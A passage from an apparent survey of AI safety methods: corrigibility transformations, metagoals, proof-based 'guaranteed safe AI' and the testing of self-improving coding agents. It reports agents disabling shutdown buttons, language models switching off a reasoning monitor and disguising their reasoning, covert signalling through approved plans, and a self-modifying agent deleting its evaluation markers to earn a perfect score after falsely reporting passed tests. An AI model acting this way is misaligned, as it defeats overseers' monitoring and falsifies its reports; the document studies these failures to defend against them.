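
### A goal that accepts correction

A realistic agent given a slightly wrong version of any of these goals will try to keep it. A corrigible agent accepts correction, shutdown or a change of goal from the people authorised to make it, so designers could start with a flawed goal and repair it later.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) lists five conditions for corrigibility, based on earlier work by Soares and colleagues. The agent shuts down when asked, has no incentive to prevent the request, has no incentive to cause it, builds only agents that also obey such requests, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal. These conditions are hard to meet together. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, describes an agent that must cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. If refusing is impossible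 or reduces its reward, the agent first detours to a button that disables the requests. If it earns a reward for shutting down, it keeps returning to the tile until a request arrives.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if its goal were certain to survive every update sent through designated channels. An agent with such a goal gains nothing by interfering with updates. Hudson then gives a method for turning almost any goal into a corrigible one:

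1. Start with a reward function *R* and a discount factor γ. The rewards may depend on anything except which goal the agent has.
2. Attach a choice to every action *a*, so that the agent can reject updates (*a*₀) or accept them (*a*₁) at no cost.
3. Calculate *Q*(*s*, *a*₀), the total discounted reward the agent would expect under the original goal if it took action *a* in state *s*, rejected updates, and went on pursuing that goal.
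4. Give the agent a new reward of *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) for rejecting and *Q*(*s*, *a*₀) + δ for accepting, where δ is a positive bonus.
5. Set the new discount factor to zero, so that the agent considers only its immediate reward, and pay that reward when the agent selects an action, before it carries the action out.

The agent still plans ahead, because *Q* includes the future. But its score for accepting an update is calculated as though it had refused.

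Suppose the target is worth 32 and loses 5% of its value with every step. The direct route takes 10 steps, and the route past the button takes 14. An agent that takes the direct route and accepts requests has a 90% chance of being shut down on the way. With a bonus of 8, the values are:

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject requests | 19.2 | 19.2 |
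| Direct route, accept requests | 1.9 | 27.2 |
| Button first, reject requests | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Button first, accept requests | 15.6 | 23.6 |

The original agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. The transformed agent takes the same route but agrees to shut down, because the bonus is worth more than refusing. It has no reason to press the button, since it can refuse freely and the detour would waste four steps.

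The same change leads the clip agent, which had refused to switch to staples, to accept the switch. It still receives 10 for refusing, but now receives 10 + δ instead of 0 for accepting, so the expected loss of clips no longer counts against the correction.

### What the corrigibility theorem covers

Hudson proves that the transformed goal is always corrigible. The new reward uses only the value of rejecting updates, so guaranteeing that the original goal survives updates does not change the reward and therefore cannot change the best action.

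The theorem also establishes that the transformed agent's expected reward up to the first update request, measured by the original goal, equals that of an agent with the original goal. Both agents take the same actions in the world and differ only in whether they would accept an update. This part of the theorem assumes that the world responds to agents' actions and not to their goals, much like the fairness assumption for updateless agents. Hudson expects corrigible agents to benefit if the assumption fails, since people are probably more willing to cooperate with them.

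The agent cannot increase its reward by rewriting the scoring code, because the change comes too late to affect the reward for that action, and later rewards do not count. A transformed chess player therefore has no incentive to reset its utility function to 1.

The basic version doesn't make the agent build corrigible successors. A successor that nobody can switch to staples makes at least as many clips as one that accepts correction, and may make more. Hudson's extended version lets the agent reject updates to every agent it creates, so that a corrigible successor no longer counts as a loss. It then subtracts a penalty for creating a successor that isn't corrigible or that could create agents that aren't. The penalty is larger than the range of *Q*, so if *Q* runs from 0 to 10, 11 is enough.

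This proof by induction about successors assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible ones. Hudson does not fully define the list, but suggests that in the short term it could contain actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. Compiling the list for arbitrary programs would need a general verifier, but a cautious designer could do as the proof gate does and list every action that creates a successor without a proof.

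*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* reports a different kind of guarantee for agents that create other agents. If the agent's learned parts and planning are accurate to within a small error, the probability that it violates any of the safety conditions has an upper limit.

### Tests of the transformation

Hudson trained small neural networks in a grid with two shutdown tiles, each with a 90% chance of sending a signal. One tile was a designated channel and the other was not, so the intended behaviour was to disable only the second. The table gives the results for the designated tile over 64 training runs, when both tiles were active at the start:

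| Training method | Disabled the designated tile | Refused its request | Accepted its request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11% | 78% | 6% |
| Large reward for accepting | 11% | 75% | 9% |
| Refusal impossible | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 3% | 0% | 89% |

Because the signal came only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted almost every request. When the designated tile was off from the start, all of the agents reached the target.

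In a second grid, agents earned rewards for picking fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. The transformed agents ended up with the new policy in 95% to 98% of tests, depending on the amount of fruit, compared with about 5% for agents given standard training. A large reward for accepting updates did almost as well when fruit was plentiful (96%), but worse when it was scarce (74%).

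Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. He told the models to cheat, and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop their code from running if it detected cheating. When the models could switch the monitor off and their goal was to pass without getting caught, they switched it off 73% of the time and tried to disguise their reasoning in 17% of cases. With a goal based on the transformation, these figures fell to 1% and 0.1%. The models still cheated 92% of the time, as intended, because the transformation changes only how a model responds to correction.

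The language-model result is weaker evidence than the grid experiments because the new instructions told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor". A model that follows instructions would leave the monitor on for that reason alone. Nobody has yet shown that a large model trained on transformed rewards acquires the corrigible goal.

Even a perfectly corrigible agent can do great harm before anyone asks it to stop, or destroy the channel for requests as a side effect. Hudson accepts this and suggests combining the transformation with incentives for caution. The transformation also gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates in ways that don't set back its goal, so designers have to make sure every way of blocking them sets it back at least slightly. Whoever controls the designated channel can give the agent a worse goal as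 easily as a better one. Hudson therefore argues for care over who may send updates and which updates they may send, for example through regulation or oversight bodies.

### Goals about how goals change

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has long treated preserving a goal as separate from specifying its content. *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel, 2010) calls a system "steadfast" if it pursues the same goals for a long time. The paper describes a system that can replace most of its own programs. A fixed program controls the search for replacements, and an outside evaluator, the "parent", scores every possible future. One of the goals in the evaluator is to preserve this arrangement. Goertzel conjectured that such a system would provably keep its design if the evaluator works correctly and nobody interferes with the hardware. He thought it would be much harder to build an evaluator that updates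 the goals as the world changes while keeping their original spirit.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, no longer expects fixed parts to constrain an advanced system. He argues that the changeable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, or that the system will persuade or bribe somebody to alter them. He proposes instead to give the system metagoals, which are goals about how its other goals may change. One kind aims at goals that settle down, and another at goals that keep changing at a moderate pace.

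For stable goals he uses the contraction mapping theorem. Let *x* describe the system's behaviour over a period as a probability distribution over its possible states, and let *F*(*x*) describe the next period, after the system has modified itself. Let *d* measure the distance between two descriptions. *F* is a contraction if there is a number *c* below 1 such that, for all *x* and *y*,

*d*(*F*(*x*), *F*(*y*)) ≤ *c* · *d*(*x*, *y*)

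Repeated modification then brings the system ever closer to a single description *x*\* that *F* leaves unchanged (*F*(*x*\*) = *x*\*). The total drift is at most the size of the first change divided by 1 − *c*. If the first change moves the system by 0.01 and *c* is 0.9, the system will never be more than 0.1 from where it began. Goertzel requires only that *F* be a contraction on average.

The theorem is awkward for designers because *x*\* depends on *F* and not on the starting point. Suppose a heater program replaces its target temperature *t* with 0.9*t* + 2.5 at each rewrite. This is a contraction with *c* = 0.9, so the target approaches 25 degrees whether the owner first set it to 20 or to 10. A program that never changed its target would not be a contraction, since two different targets would stay the same distance apart.

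Designers can build the intended goal into *F*. For example, the rule 0.9*t* + 2 makes the target settle at 20. They can also require the condition only within a small region around the original goal, as long as no rewrite leads out of it. Both approaches work mathematically, but the designers must already have a good goal.

For moderate change, Goertzel also uses Schauder's theorem. It says that if *F* is continuous and maps a non-empty, convex and compact set of descriptions into itself, then *F* leaves at least one description in the set unchanged. A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Compact means roughly that a finite number of points can approximate the whole set to any accuracy. The unchanged description can be a steady pattern of slow change, so the goals themselves can still change.

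This theorem assumes less about *F* but also guarantees less. There may be many such descriptions, and the theorem gives no method for finding one. Approximate versions find an *x* that changes by less than a chosen ε when *F* is applied once more, but this does not limit the change from later rewrites. Limiting the change per rewrite does not limit the total either. If each rewrite may move the goal by 0.001, a thousand rewrites can move it by 1. Goertzel accepts such movement because he thinks human values are ambiguous and still evolving, so that no exact copy of them would stay suitable. Slow change also gives people time to notice a change they dislike and act on it, if the system still lets them.

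In the most flexible version, the metagoal and the measure *d* may also change gradually. A system could then stay within a limit on the pace of change partly by altering the measure. If each of 100 rewrites made the unit of distance 1% longer, a change measured as 0.01 at the end would be about 2.7 times as large as one measured as 0.01 at the start.

Goertzel says he only sketches the proofs, and that nobody will fully solve the problem in a general and realistic way. To apply either theorem, a verifier would have to establish how *F* treats every description in the set, that is, how the system would rewrite itself starting from each one. He offers the metagoals as a way to influence how a system develops, without an absolute guarantee, and suggests that developers start experimenting with them in existing systems.

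## Proofs against a model of the world

Designers can try to limit what an AI does to the world instead of choosing what it should aim at. They write down which effects are acceptable and describe how the world responds to the AI's actions. An action goes ahead only if a proof shows that its effects will be acceptable.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave this approach its name and divided it into three components:

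- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model has to cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the specification. Where the designers are unsure, it should allow for too many possibilities rather than too few.

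### Heating a room

Suppose an AI manages the heating of a room. Every ten minutes it submits a plan listing the minutes in which the heater will be on. The specification is that the room never gets warmer than 26 degrees. The world model has three assumptions:

- While the heater is on, the room warms by at most 0.3 degrees a minute.
- While the heater is off, the room does not get warmer.
- The thermometer is never wrong by more than 0.5 degrees.

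If the thermometer shows *r* and the plan includes *k* minutes of heating, the room will be no warmer than *r* + 0.5 + 0.3*k* at any time in the next ten minutes. The verifier approves the plan if this number is at most 26. At a reading of 24 degrees, it allows up to five minutes of heating. If it refuses a plan, the heater stays off for ten minutes.

The proof is by induction. If the room is at 26 degrees or below when a period starts, an approved plan keeps it within that limit, and so does leaving the heater off. The room therefore never exceeds 26 degrees, however many periods follow. The model doesn't predict the temperature, so the proof would still hold if a real heater added 0.1 degrees in one minute and 0.25 in the next.

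The specification covers the room's temperature, not the AI's aims. An AI whose goal was to waste electricity would request ten minutes of heating every time, and the verifier would reject the request whenever it might overheat the room. The AI could also rewrite itself completely between plans without affecting the proof, which is only about plans. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore place no conditions on how developers produce the AI, and it need not be interpretable. Rice's theorem is no obstacle because the verifier never has to classify arbitrary programs. Changes in the AI's own concepts don't affect the specification, which uses the verifier's model.

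In return, the designers must make sure that the AI cannot affect the room in any other way. If it persuades a tenant to plug in a second heater, the second assumption is false and the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible actions and requiring the proof to hold for every action in the set. But if the tenant might switch on the second heater at any time, the room may get warmer even with the first one off. The verifier then cannot prove any plan safe, including its own fallback.

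An untrustworthy AI could also use its approved plans to send messages. At a reading of 24 degrees, it can heat during any five or fewer of the ten minutes, which gives 638 possible plans. Its choice can carry about nine bits of information to anyone watching the heater. Nora Ammann, who worked on the 2024 paper, discusses this problem in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give it or decline. A weaker remedy is to limit the choice. If all heating had to come at the start of the period, only six plans would remain, and the choice would carry less than three bits.

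### How strong each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table gives some of the levels:

| Component | Weak | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained simulator that nobody can interpret | causal models that human experts have fully audited | none, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
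| Specification | the intuitions of human judges | hand-written rules for a few limited properties | everything people might want in every context |
| Verifier | improvised tests | tests that would cover every input if they ran for ever | a proof short enough for people to read |

The room needs only the middle level for its model and specification. An AI that manages an economy would need far more. The authors expect that AI could write parts of such a model as programs for people to audit, but some systems may be too complex for any model to be both accurate and easy to interpret.

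One argument for modelling the world instead of the AI is that the world may be simpler. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. The argument leaves open which is easier to model in other fields.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending proofs to hardware. Powerful chips would run only programs that come with a proof of compliance, and machines such as drones would check a "provable contract" before acting. Other contracts would restrict changes to these contracts, much as a self-modifying system's gate must govern its own replacement. They argue that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible. This holds as long as the proof's assumptions are true of the physical machine. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties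 of the hardware.

### Britain's programme

In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific world models with mathematical proofs. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into work on this approach, and its Safeguarded AI programme has been under way since mid-2024.

ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields while a gatekeeper checked its outputs. It hoped that this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI had advanced faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building general tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so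 the programme turned to making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that progress had refuted one of the original hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The agency now funds eight cybersecurity projects on subjects ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is technical adviser.

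In August 2026 ARIA moved Dalrymple's research area into another, Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to the notice on *Mathematics for Safe AI*, the old remit continues in full and the change affected no active funding. That autumn, Innovate UK Business Connect's page *ARIA* still advertised £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team to build a cybersecurity product, to be verified with AI and then attacked by a second team using AI tools. The programme, due to end in late 2027, has kept its mathematical tools but no longer depends on persuading the world to put advanced AI behind gatekeepers.

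### Does a proof about a model protect anyone?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that the approach would not produce strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI in the near term. One of his examples was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to check that its software would not fail because of programming errors, but they had proved nothing about the landing or about what would happen if a transistor failed.

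Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. The room's model is an example, since "at most 0.3 degrees a minute" is true of many different heaters. She also recommends a monitor that compares observations with the model and switches to a cautious backup system if they disagree. In the room, a reading that rose by more than 4 degrees in ten minutes would show that an assumption was false, because heating can account for at most 3 degrees and thermometer errors for 1 more.

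But a monitor can detect only errors that show up in its observations. Suppose a draught makes the thermometer always read 3 degrees too low. The readings still rise and fall as the model predicts, so the monitor never reacts. When the thermometer reads 24 degrees, the verifier approves five minutes of heating in a room that is already at 27.

Dickson also objected that an accurate prediction needs data about the starting state of the world, which nobody has for most of these threats. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety. Dickson thought such a proof would require simulating years of a new virus's effects on a whole human body, which has an estimated 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Dalrymple and colleagues had conceded that a perfect theory of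 physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells that people have to learn from data.

Ammann answered that complete data are necessary only for exact predictions. To show that a virus cannot infect people, she proposed checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus would be harmless. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and she accepted that it was too hard for current methods.

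Omohundro proposed a simpler scheme, in which a biosafety board would list the sequences it considers safe and the machine would refuse to make any other. The world model would then have to describe only the machine. This is a good answer to the objection about data, because comparing an order with a list requires no biology. For the same reason, the proof gives no evidence that the listed sequences are safe, and the scheme relies entirely on the board for that.

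Engineers already use approximate models of this kind for aircraft controllers, but nobody has yet produced one for viruses or for human society. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* was therefore too sweeping in calling it "risible" to claim that useful approximations are feasible. The commenter also said that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This is mistaken, because designers have reason to monitor the assumptions that a guarantee depends on.

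### Guarantees and estimates

Dickson's third objection was that engineers who model bridges or drones estimate the failure rate, whereas supporters of guaranteed safe AI expect proofs that it is zero. Ammann called this a false choice because a proof can establish, for example, that the probability of failure is at most 1%.

Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. Each step of the heating system lasts ten minutes, so a year has 52,560 steps. If ε is one in a million, the lower bound on the probability that the room stays at or below 26 degrees all year is about 95%. If ε is one in 100,000, the lower bound is about 59%.

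This is the same formula that made a million untested rewrites look dangerous, and relying on a world model brings that risk back at every step where an assumption might fail. Dickson is right that the final figure is an estimate, since ε has to be measured and no proof can supply it. But unlike a test result, the estimate rests on a proof that covers every plan as long as the assumptions hold, including plans an adversary chooses because nobody thought to test them.

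Adversaries also make the problem harder. Omohundro pointed out that engineers build reliable bridges by following design rules, and that a computer could check a proof that a new design follows them. A critic replied that these rules work because the people who use them want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could look for a design that satisfies every rule and still has a fatal weakness. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries, and argued that designers should therefore prove safety against every attack available to a specified class of adversaries. The proof would then depend on whether the designers specified the right class.

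Ammann limits the approach to well-understood fields, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She does not recommend it for chatbots, because people can use language in too many ways for anyone to specify safety. She also restricts it to AI that cannot discover and exploit new physical principles from inside a computer. A self-improving AI might eventually gain that ability, and a proof based on known physics could then miss some of the ways it can act.

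### Proofs of real software

Software is a favourable case because a chip's designers have already specified what each instruction should do, but proofs about it used to be extremely laborious. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps other programs from interfering with one another, took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Ammann recounts in the programme thesis that verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board.

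In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs came to about 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, 2026).

The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each library has small test programs for this purpose. According to the Russian technology news site OpenNET (2026), the researchers automatically turned these tests into specifications, where the theorem to prove is that no input causes a crash.

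EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that 239 compiled test programs exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could have established this.

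The theorems apply only to a mathematical model of one type of processor, RISC-V, running Linux, and to single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time. They cover only the parts of a library that its test programs use. Above all, they do not show that a library works correctly. An image library that turned every photograph black without crashing would satisfy the specification.

The comparison with seL4's 20 person-years exaggerates how much the effort of verification has fallen, because seL4's verifiers proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, not just that it never crashes. Claude has also proved properties of this stronger kind. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a program for compressing data, conforms to the published standard for its format, which someone had to write first.

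By looking for proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in the libexpat library that let certain inputs overflow the memory reserved for them. A proof can fail because the program lacks the property, so a failed proof can point to a bug.

### When the specification is wrong

A correct proof gives no protection against an attack that the specification leaves out. Cryptographers learned this from systems they called "provably secure". MIRI gives the example of an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979. The recipient picks two large secret primes and publishes their product *n*. The sender encrypts a number by squaring it and transmitting the remainder after division by *n*. Rabin proved that anyone who could reverse this step could also find the two primes, which cryptographers believed was too hard.

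The proof starts with someone who has a method for finding square roots in this arithmetic. They pick a random number *r*, square it, and use the method to find a square root *s* of the result. Such a square normally has four roots, so half the time *s* is neither *r* nor *n* − *r*. In that case, the difference between *r* and *s* shares exactly one prime with *n*.

For example, let *n* be 77 and *r* be 10. The square of 10 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The four square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the method returns 45, subtracting 10 gives 35, whose largest common factor with 77 is 7. The secret primes are therefore 7 and 11.

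Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the user into decrypting a message the attacker had chosen. Decrypting means finding a square root, so the user would be supplying the method that the proof describes. The theorem was correct, but it assumed an attacker who never sees the user decrypt anything.

Other attacks used information that the specification did not mention. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of RSA encryption by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Attackers have also recovered secrets by measuring a computer's power use or the radio waves it gives off. Security proofs usually leave out such physical effects.

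Verified systems can also fail where they meet unverified ones. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems, in which several computers work together. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs came from false assumptions, mostly about the places where verified code connected to unverified code. In the heating system, that place is the thermometer.

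### Attacks that nobody has to list

Designers can rule out many attacks without having to think of each one. The heater program's specification, for example, requires only that the heater stay off above 25 degrees. An attacker might send the program a message too long for the memory reserved for it, so that the excess overwrites part of the program with code that turns the heater on at 30 degrees. If someone has proved that the compiled program meets the specification for every possible input, no such message can exist.

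The specification does not mention messages, memory or attackers. The same proof rules out every other way of taking over the program through its inputs, including ways nobody has invented yet, because a successful takeover would let the attacker break the rule. Almost any specification that forbids something the attacker could make the machine do has this effect.

This is a strong argument for proving that software does what it should, and it fits the experience with seL4. It does not cover Rabin's scheme, because Rivest's attacker never takes over the program but uses its correct decryptions. It also does not cover attacks on the hardware or secrets that leak through timing, unless the model includes them.

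An AI behind a verified gatekeeper is in a similar position. A proof can show that no plan the AI writes will corrupt the gatekeeper's code, but the AI could still find a harmful plan that the specification allows.

### What cheap proof changes

Suppose it takes one person-year to write and review a specification and 20 to prove that a program meets it. The specification is then about 5% of the work. If AI reduces the proof to one week, the specification becomes about 98% of the work. Ammann similarly expects that, as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will have to rest mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which are "exactly the artifacts humans need to understand and audit carefully".

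AI can help with this work as well. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it criticise specifications and look for cases in which two versions disagree. It can also write them. ScienceToStartup, a site that summarises research, describes a test in which Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of a set of programming problems, though the benchmark's own scoring accepted only 81.3%. So people could disagree about whether a specification was right even for short programs with an intended answer to compare against, and no such answer exists for "the AI does no harm".

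Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a measure which normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for it. Easier proof increases this danger when the AI writes the program as well as the proof. A program that reads its input and immediately exits satisfies the no-crash specification. This did not matter for the 123 libraries, because programmers had already written them to do useful work and Claude changed them only to fix bugs. But if developers asked an AI for any program that provably never crashes, one that exits immediately would be the easiest to supply. A self-modifying system that must prove each rewrite safe is in the same position, because it designs its own successor and the checker compares that successor only with the specification.

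## What is checked in self-improving agents today

Researchers have built many agents that rewrite their own code. These agents make a rewrite first and then score the result on test problems, without proving anything about their successors. Schmidhuber's design in *Goedel Machines*, by contrast, makes a rewrite only after proving it useful.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites itself

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that edits its own program. The agent consists of a language model, which stays fixed, and ordinary code that instructs the model and gives it tools. The first version had one tool for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting files. An archive stores the versions, and each round has five steps:

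1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes an improvement to itself.
3. The parent edits its code to make the improvement, which produces a new version.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks and receives a score.
5. If the new version runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

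Any archived version can become a parent, even one with a low score. This mattered because the best agent's ancestors include two versions that scored lower than their parents.

After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks in existing Python projects, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent had learned, for example, to replace a particular string instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts and choose the best. The gains also held with a newer model than the one used during the run. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original code solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved code solved 59.5%.

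*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two later systems that vary the design. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how well a version's whole line of descendants performs, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task.

### What replaces the goal predicate

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a version's influence on later versions depends mostly on its score:

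*s*(*A*) = (1/*n*) · Σ_i *r*(*A*, *t*_i)

Here *t*₁ to *t*_n are the test tasks, and *r*(*A*, *t*_i) is 1 if version *A* solved task *t*_i on that run and 0 if it did not. The designers therefore know only how many of these *n* tasks *A* solved on one occasion. This count does not describe what *A* aims at, and nothing about *A*'s successors follows from it.

The samples were small because testing is expensive. On SWE-bench, each version first attempted 10 tasks, the more promising ones attempted 60, and only the best attempted 200. On Polyglot, the largest sample during the run was 50 tasks, and the best agent solved 38.0% of them. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same agent on the full benchmark, it solved 30.7%. The starting agent had scored about 14% on both the sample and the full benchmark.

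Choosing the highest of many noisy scores tends to produce such a gap. If 80 agents each have a 30% chance of solving any task and each attempts 50 tasks, the highest score will be about 46% on average, even though all the agents are equally good.

Zhang and colleagues chose tests because they considered it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Machines have since become much better at writing proofs, but a proof that a new tool helps a coding agent would still need axioms describing how the agent's language model was trained and what tasks the agent will face. Nobody has an exact description of either.

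### A perfect score for removing the evidence

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in the agent. The language model sometimes wrote an imaginary tool call and result. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had not run any.

To measure this, the agent's code wrote markers into its records whenever it really used a tool. A scoring program then searched the model's text for these markers, which meant the model was imitating a tool call if they appeared there. The highest possible score was 2. One version reached 1.67 by reducing the fault. Another reached 2 after only two rewrites but still had the fault. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, so the scoring program could not detect the fault.

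Ring and Orseau's imaginary agent with a delusion box behaves in the same way, changing what its sensors report but not the world. The coding agent could not see the scoring program while it was rewriting itself, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when it could. Hiding the program was not enough to prevent the cheating, because the program relied on markers that came from code the agent could edit.

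### How many tests would it take?

Suppose a successor takes a forbidden action on a fraction *p* of its tasks, and testers draw independent test tasks at random from the same source. The chance that it passes *n* tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, the testers need this chance to be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of one in a thousand, this is 2.9957/0.0010005, or 2,995 tests. For small *p*, the answer is always close to 3/*p*. The same formula gives the failure rate that a smaller number of perfect tests can rule out:

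| Tests without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 63% |
| 10 | above 26% |
| 200 | above 1.5% |
| 2,995 | above 0.1% |
| 3 million | above one in a million |

The experiment on imaginary tool calls tested each version on three tasks. Zhang and colleagues argued that an agent that showed this fault on one task would probably show it on others. That argument is reasonable for a frequent fault but does not help with a rare one.

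The 2,995 tests also apply to only one program. After a rewrite, the successor is a different program, so the testers have to start again unless they can show that the rewrite did not change the relevant behaviour. For 80 successors, they would need 239,600 tests.

Even that many tests is too few for 80 successors, because each set of tests has a 5% chance of passing a successor whose failure rate is one in a thousand. If all 80 had that failure rate, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95^80, or 98%. To keep the total risk below 5%, the testers can allow each successor a risk of 0.05/80, which requires 7,375 tests per successor and 590,000 in total. A million successors would need about 16,800 tests each, or 17 billion in total.

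A proof gate also has to check every successor, but a valid proof covers all inputs. The risk of a false axiom or a faulty checker does not have to be divided among the successors.

### Accepting changes under an error budget

Wu and colleagues build this division of risk into the Statistical Gödel Machine. The designers choose a total risk δ, such as 5%, of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement. Before the *k*th attempt to confirm a change, the system freezes the current version and the candidate, and sets aside a share of the budget:

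α_k = δ/(*k*(*k* + 1))

It then compares the two versions on newly drawn examples and accepts the candidate only if a result that good would have a probability of at most α_k without a real improvement. Each attempt uses up its share of δ, even if it fails. With δ at 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. Since 1/(*k*(*k* + 1)) equals 1/*k* − 1/(*k* + 1), the shares never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are.

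The proof that the total risk stays below δ is short. The chance of at least one error is no greater than the sum of the chances of the separate errors, and that sum is at most δ. The attempts need not be independent, so the guarantee holds even though each candidate depends on what happened to earlier ones. It does require that:

- the test examples are fresh draws from a stated source, which the system makes after fixing the candidate
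- the score and the source of examples stay the same
- the system cannot alter the evaluator, its access to test data or the record of the budget.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues let a program for numerical integration adjust its own settings in 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When eight quick tests were enough to accept a change, 76.5% of the runs accepted at least one that was not an improvement. With the error budget, no run did. The final version also solved slightly more problems (77.7% instead of 75.8%), but the error budget required about nine times as many tests. A simpler rule, which allowed a 5% risk at every attempt, did just as well on this problem with fewer tests.

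They also trained an image classifier. In each of two rounds, they continued its training at three preset learning rates, which determine how much each training step changes the weights, and proposed the version that did best on a set of development images. The first candidate and its predecessor then classified 25,000 randomly drawn confirmation images. Only the candidate was right on 3,941 of them, and only the predecessor on 954, so the system accepted the change. The second candidate scored 0.4 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the development images. On the 25,000 confirmation images, only the candidate was right on 401 and only the predecessor on 405, so the system kept the predecessor.

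The shrinking shares make later improvements harder to accept. In a simulation with at most 512 observations per attempt, the test would detect a small improvement 29% of the time at a risk of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth attempt's share. The best possible test would detect it at most 14.6% of the time. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from any one attempt has a fixed limit, the system can expect to accept only a finite number of changes. To keep accepting changes indefinitely, it has to gather stronger and stronger evidence.

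The guarantee concerns the average score. Suppose a change helps on one task in a hundred but deletes the user's files on one in a million. If the score counts both cases equally, the change raises the average and so meets the system's own standard for accepting it.

### Gains on some tasks and losses on others

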